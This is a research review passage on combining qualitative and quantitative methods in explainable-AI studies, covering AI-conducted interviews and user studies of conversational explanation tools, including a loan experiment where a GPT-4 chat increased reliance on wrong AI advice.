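Interview and survey results often disagree, and researchers can be tempted to believe whichever is more convenient. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial that randomly assigned 126 people aged 60 or over to receive advice on welfare benefits immediately or six months later. Standard scales of health and well-being showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 of the participants, those who had gained money described eating better, paying their bills and having "peace of mind".

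Moffatt and colleagues took six steps to investigate:

1. They asked whether the two methods addressed the same question. The questions were related but different.
2. They checked the quality of each part. The trial was too small to detect modest effects, and 14% of those who qualified for money had not received any by the first follow-up.
3. They compared the interviewees with the other participants and found only small differences.
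4. They collected more data, which confirmed both results.
5. They checked whether the advice had worked as expected. About 60% of the participants were already receiving benefits before the study, so there was less to gain.
6. They compared the scales with what people had described. No scale measured independence, and the mental health scales missed the relief from money worries.

They conclude that the mismatch in the last step was mostly responsible. That is plausible, but all the interviewees viewed the advice positively, regardless of how much they had gained from it, and some may have done so partly out of gratitude or politeness. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* (2016) applies the same six steps to another trial, in which the interviews were again more favourable than the measurements.

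The steps transfer well to explanation tools. The fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations but didn't make better decisions. At step six, researchers would ask whether the explanations helped with something that dollar regret leaves out, such as justifying a decision to a customer. If a new measure showed no benefit either, the merchant should give the measured decisions more weight than the analysts' confidence when deciding what to show.

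### Using logs to guide interviews

Logs can help researchers decide whom to interview. Fetters and colleagues describe a study of heart-attack care in which researchers used medical records in this way. They used death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, to identify hospitals with good and bad results. They studied how some of each worked, then surveyed a national sample to test the explanations they had formed.

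The GAM Coach researchers could have done the same with their logs by interviewing some of the eight people who kept a default plan and some of those who went through the most batches. Someone may be at an extreme by chance or because of an interruption, so it would help to interview a few people picked at random as well.

Researchers can also use logs to decide what to ask in interviews. In *Implementing traumatic brain injury screening in behavioral health treatment settings* (2023), researchers used the results of an initial quantitative phase to choose interviewees and write the interview guide. *User Personas for eHealth Regarding the Self-Management of Depressive Symptoms* (2025) describes the same approach in the design of health software. For GAM Coach, an obvious question would be why people so often changed an acceptable range again right after setting it.

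Interviewers can also go through a recording of a participant's session, and a log makes it easy to jump to the right moment. GAM Coach's questions about two skipped plans were a small automated version of this.

Naqvi and colleagues interviewed people straight after their session and asked when they had trusted a SHAP chart blindly. People often don't notice when they are doing this, which makes the question hard to answer. If the log showed that a participant had answered a question about the ages in four seconds, the interviewer could open that chart and ask what they had looked at.

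### Interviews conducted by AI models

AI interviewers could reduce the trade-off between the depth of the 11 observed sessions and the larger number of survey responses, 197. An AI model could ask each respondent which numbers seemed good. Human interviewers would need nearly 100 hours to conduct 197 half-hour interviews, not counting scheduling.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers. University students talked by text chat about times when they had needed help with their studies. Of these students, 20 were interviewed by a small AI model and 21 by two non-experts with some training in interviewing. All the interviewers followed the same guide, and the students knew whether theirs was an AI or a human.

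| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Total text from the student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI model collected 65% more text than the human interviewers because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while they took 39. The extra text wasn't necessarily deeper. Students gave the AI model shorter answers, though this difference could be due to chance, and only students interviewed by the AI model skipped questions. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum number of questions the researchers allowed, so some students may have tired of the follow-ups.

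The difference in how specific the answers were is small, but the study can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, which would be a considerable loss of depth. The two raters gave the same score only 53% of the time, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

The AI interviewer was less reliable than the table suggests. On the first day, it repeated questions and in one interview produced long passages unrelated to the subject. Guven and colleagues discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and repaired the system, so the comparison describes the repaired version. They kept the first day's human interviews, and excluding the whole day did not change their conclusions. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, so a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a researcher who sent an interview link to 200 people might not discover a fault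 until it had spoiled many interviews.

Researchers who have built or tried these systems recommend modest uses. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents a platform for such interviews, calls the results promising but says they do not show that AI can replace expert interviewers. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on voice interviews that participants could start from a link, without an appointment. It recommends them for short, focused, low-risk work, with a pilot test and a person checking the AI model's output.

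The students and their subject were unrelated to explanation tools, so this is only indirect evidence about interviewing data scientists or doctors. Guven and colleagues also held their interviews on campus, partly to stop participants from using AI to write their answers. In online interviews, the people who fooled the first screening by Naqvi and colleagues could also fool an AI interviewer, which might be less likely than a human on a video call to detect them.

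Planted faults would make a good test of AI interviewers. Data scientists would first look for the faults in the census data while the software logged their work. An AI model would then interview half of them, chosen at random, and an experienced human would interview the rest. Both interviewers would have the logs. Independent readers would judge from the transcripts why each person had missed the spike at 38, without knowing whether the interviewer was an AI or a human. If they could identify the reason as often from the AI interviews as from the human ones, researchers could use AI interviewers to ask the follow-up questions that Kaur and colleagues could not ask their 197 survey respondents.

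## Explanations by conversation: tests with a few experts and with many lay users

Most of the tools so far show charts, lists or sliders, so users have to know which of these will answer their question. Conversational explanation tools let them type the question instead. The few experts who have tried such tools in published tests liked them. Results with lay users are more mixed. Some lay users learned more about a model from a conversation than from a written report, but in the largest experiment the people who talked to a language model were the most likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

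### How the tools answer

A rejected loan applicant might type "Would it help if I borrowed less?" The software has to turn that into a calculation. In the Explainability Assistant, an open-source tool from Estonia, a large language model does this. It receives the question, the conversation so far and a list of about 20 functions, which can compute SHAP scores, search for small changes that would alter a prediction, or rerun a prediction with a new value. The language model picks a function and its inputs, such as the case and the loan amount. Ordinary code then runs the function on the predictive model. Users can confuse the predictive model with the language model.

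Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, tested the choices of four language models on two sets of 100 questions with known right answers. The best model made exactly the right choice for 94% of the questions in one set and 93% in the other. TalkToModel, an influential earlier tool, had reached 76.8%.

### Three energy specialists

The first user test used a model that forecasts an office building's hourly electricity use from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the previous hour's use. Three specialists with 10 to 20 years in the energy sector answered five questions with a dashboard, then five matching questions with the assistant. The dashboard offered the same model and explanations as the assistant, but through tabs and sliders. In each set, the specialists had to find the model's prediction in a given case, the feature that had contributed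 most, the forecast at 20 degrees indoors, the size of the error, and another example of a change that altered the forecast. They worked through a Google form in their own time, with no observer.

The three specialists got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. Their ratings differed more. All three gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for willingness to use it again, while they gave the dashboard between 2 and 4.

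Krjutškov and colleagues list the study's main limits. It had three participants and covered one domain, and nobody could watch the specialists work or hear them think aloud. All three also used the dashboard first, so practice may have made the assistant seem easier. The researchers could have reduced this problem by having one specialist start with the assistant.

A more serious problem is their claim about reliance. They say they designed the study to measure appropriate reliance, and they take the specialists' more moderate trust ratings (between 3 and 5) as a sign of healthy caution. But participants only had to look things up and never had to decide whether to act on a forecast that might be wrong, so the study can't show whether the specialists would have relied on the model too much.

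### Five people with healthcare backgrounds

A month later, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, repeated the comparison with a model that predicts heart disease. This time some participants started with the assistant and others with the dashboard. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose questionnaires suggested that they had used AI dishonestly or taken part only for the money. The remaining five were mostly students of medicine, physiotherapy or public health, along with a radiotherapist, so "expert" overstates the qualifications of some of them.

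The clearest difference came from a question about which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five participants answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that matters most across all patients. If the interface made no difference, those four would all do better with the same interface about one time in eight, so the count alone proves little. The written comments are more convincing. Two participants said they couldn't tell whether the question was about the patient or the average, because the dashboard shows both charts side by side.

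The assistant caused a different mistake. When the researchers asked which model made the heart-disease predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the simple decision tree that made them. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by what they think of chatbots.

The median participant rated the assistant two points higher than the other interface on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust or future use. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on every measure.

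In follow-up interviews with three of the five participants, all three recommended combining the two interfaces. One proposed a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another wanted dashboard charts inside the chat. This is an easy answer when an interviewer asks you to choose. But two of the three researchers had helped to build the assistant, so pressure to please them would have favoured it, which makes the participants' refusal to pick it fairly credible.

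Barbu and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't run significance tests. They note that participants worked unsupervised, that the study covered only one dashboard and one language model, and that the results may not carry over to models that are harder to inspect.

### Lay users who had to predict the model

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, recruited 200 people through Prolific and used their ability to predict a model's output as a proxy for understanding. The model classified whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants first predicted its answers from intuition, then studied a series of cases with explanations, and then predicted the answers for the original cases again.

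Half of the participants got all the explanations in a written report. The others chose questions from a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. To avoid misunderstandings, the researchers did not include typed input or a language model.

The chat group predicted the model better at the end. The published test statistic (U = 1,003, for groups of 54 and 53) also gives the size of the effect:

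1 − 1,003 / (54 × 53) = 0.65

This means a random member of the chat group would do better than a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The published p-value of 0.004 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.009, which is still good evidence. But the chat group did not rate its own understanding higher than the report group did.

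The study's weak point is that its analysis includes only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers excluded some people for rushing or failing attention checks, which is normal. They excluded others for justifying their final answers by a made-up feature, "Work Life Balance", that had no effect on the model. Those people may have been inattentive, but they may also have misunderstood the model, which is what the experiment was meant to measure. Reporting the results with them included would show whether their exclusion matters.

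Typed conversations have also helped lay users. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, recruited 60 people from a university and an online forum. Participants saw how three image classifiers explained the same five decisions and had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Then 20 of them talked to a language model that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, 20 talked to the same model without that training, and 20 reread the material for 15 minutes. When they repeated the test, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with the trained model, 8 with the model without that training and 2 with rereading. Self-rated understanding and trust also rose most with the trained model.

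Each person answered five questions, so 21 points is about one more right answer per person. The researchers had also chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more sensible explanations, so people who learned to favour sensible explanations would do well. The study therefore can't show what happens when a sensible explanation accompanies a wrong prediction.

### The Delft loan experiment

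An experiment at Delft University of Technology does show this. It began as Aishwarya's master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (2023), which kept 245 of 352 Prolific participants after exclusions. The published version, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), adds 61 people who used a chat run by GPT-4, for a total of 306.

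Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers had picked the applications so that the AI was right about seven and wrong about three. One group got the advice without explanations, and another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations through a menu-based chat. For one of these two groups, the chat also steered participants towards the features they had named as important. An added fifth group could type anything to GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and put them into words.

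| Average per person | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Steered menu chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI's advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
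| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. The gains from following correct answers and the losses from following wrong ones roughly cancelled out, and the differences between the groups in correct decisions could be due to chance. Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

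He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the menu chats. They also measured understanding by comparing the three features each person named as most important with the SHAP ranking, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this than the dashboard or menu groups. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

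Knowing which features a model uses doesn't tell people when it is using them badly. People whose features matched the SHAP ranking made more correct decisions, but they were also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

The GPT-4 chat's low score of 11% is the most worrying figure in the table, and He and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than the others because they recruited this group later instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the rest. The pay may also have contributed. Everyone got £4 plus a few pence per correct decision, for a task that should have taken half an hour. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes, so it earned little more than £4 an hour, and tired people may accept the advice. But this group reported being at least as engaged as the others.

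### Chat records as data

A chat log can reveal what users want and why, which researchers would normally need an interview to find out. If a loan applicant uses a slider to lower the amount from $12,000 to $9,000, the log records only those two numbers. In a chat, the same applicant might write that the roof will cost $12,000 and ask whether paying off a credit card would help instead. The researchers would then know why the smaller loan was no use.

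The two experiments in which lay users typed to language models produced records of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted 358 questions in the 40 conversations they collected. Of these, 87 were about general ideas such as what a deep learning model is, 168 were about the explanation on the screen, and 103 went further, for example by asking what would happen if part of the animal in a picture were hidden. Questions about basic concepts were the smallest group, at 24%, although the researchers stress how many people asked them. One participant asked what the colours in a SHAP chart meant, which points to a fault that a designer could fix quickly.

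An earlier experiment used a person in place of the language model. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, had 60 people chat with a human expert who posed as an AI system. Before the chat, participants who saw heat maps picked the best classifier 82% of the time, but they rated their understanding only slightly above the middle of the scale. Many questions in the study were about basic concepts and how the explanation methods worked, which helps to explain the gap, since people could use the heat maps to choose a classifier without knowing how the maps were made.

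The Delft record contains 1,946 messages from 61 people, or about three per person for each loan. Besides requests for explanations, it includes greetings, gibberish and requests for GPT-4's own opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. The requests for an opinion suggest that some people used the chat as a second adviser on the loan, although its job was only to explain the loan model. The participant who took Gemini for the heart-disease model may have seen the chat in a similar way. A log of clicks on a dashboard would not show either misunderstanding.

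But the words in a chat record aren't always the user's own. About 40% of the Delft messages came from the software's five ready-made questions. Such suggestions influence what people look at. People opened one kind of chart about 14 times on average in the menu chats, which always listed the options in the same order, but fewer than four times in the GPT-4 chat, which shuffled its suggestions. With Mindlin's fixed list, the record is a click log, but it is still useful. The 15 people who improved most clicked on questions about the effect of changing a single feature more often than the 15 who improved least, although both groups rated those explanations the least useful.

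But without the suggestions, people can ask only about things that occur to them. In a pilot for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which presents a chat tool for explaining automated plans, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the developers added a function that suggests some. If a user never asks whether the model is reliable, the log doesn't show whether they had already checked or never thought of it. Researchers could plant a fault in the model, as Kaur and colleagues did with the census data, and count how many people ask anything that would expose it.

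Records also don't show why a conversation ended. Mindlin's least successful participants asked shorter series of questions, but they may have been satisfied, bored or in a hurry. At Delft, the software made everyone view at least two explanations per loan, and few people asked for more than three, so many may have stopped soon after the software let them. Researchers could easily add one question at the end, such as "What did you still want to know?"

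Users also have little reason to tell a chatbot about problems it can't solve. In the heart-disease study, a participant who worked in primary care in Estonia pointed out that family doctors there have no access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible in a specialised X-ray, and that they record cholesterol in different units. Another participant said that a dashboard suits a clinic better because it shows that the operator has expertise. These remarks came from the questionnaire and an interview, and they matter more to a hospital than most of the questions people type to the chatbot.

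Neither expert study used chat records. Krjutškov and colleagues state in a passage on research ethics that they collected no behavioural logs. Barbu and colleagues could link each participant's conversation to their questionnaire, but their findings come from the questionnaires and interviews. This is a pity, because specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience might ask questions that no crowdworker would think of. Researchers have to be careful with chat records, which can contain confidential details, but conversations about a forecast of an office building's electricity use carry little risk.

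### Why the conclusions differ

The energy specialists rated the assistant well above the dashboard but scored almost the same with both. In Mindlin's experiment, the chat group scored higher but didn't rate its understanding any higher. The study designs probably explain much of this reversal. Each specialist used both interfaces and could rate one against the other, whereas Mindlin's participants saw only one. The specialists' questions were also too easy to show a difference between the interfaces, since anyone who gets 14 of 15 right with the dashboard has almost no room to improve.

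Only the Delft researchers measured over-reliance, and they studied lay users. The expert studies didn't test how often specialists followed wrong advice, so they are no evidence that experts are less prone to over-reliance. The experts' trust ratings can't substitute for that test. In the Delft experiment, people who trusted the AI more were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but the correlation was only −0.20, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation.

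Other differences come from the tools. People understood more with Mindlin's chat than with a written report, but no more with the similar menu chats at Delft than with a dashboard. A dashboard and a menu chat both let people choose what to see next, which a report doesn't. The most likely explanation is that people learn from choosing and that putting the answers in a chat window adds little, although the two experiments also measured understanding in different ways.

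The quality of the conversation also matters. *SimXAI* (2026) replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with a new one. Participants gave 227 correct answers with the new version and 138 with the old one, and 80% preferred the new one. The assistants may also differ in how persuasive they are. In the heart-disease version of the Explainability Assistant, the language model never receives the results of the calculations, which the software displays in fixed templates. At Delft, GPT-4 received the results and elaborated on them, which gave it more chances to make a wrong answer sound right.

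There is less evidence about how people's knowledge matters, but it suggests that beginners gain more from explanations in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that texts written by a language model to accompany explanation charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points out of 5. People who had seen less explainable AI before gained more. The clinician who rated the assistant and the dashboard equally fits this pattern, but that is one person. At Delft, a background in machine learning had no detectable link with how much people relied on the AI.

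None of these studies gave experts and lay users the same assistant and the same task. The Delft loans would suit such a test, because loan officers judge applications for a living and the researchers have published their code and data. A few dozen officers could judge the ten applications, split at random between the GPT-4 chat and the advice-only version. Prolific might supply some participants with relevant experience. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), researchers recruited 42 people there who had at least a year's work experience and made decisions as part of their jobs. If the officers also gave up most of their right answers when the AI was wrong, professional knowledge would offer little protection against a fluent explanation. Their questions to GPT-4 might show what had persuaded them.
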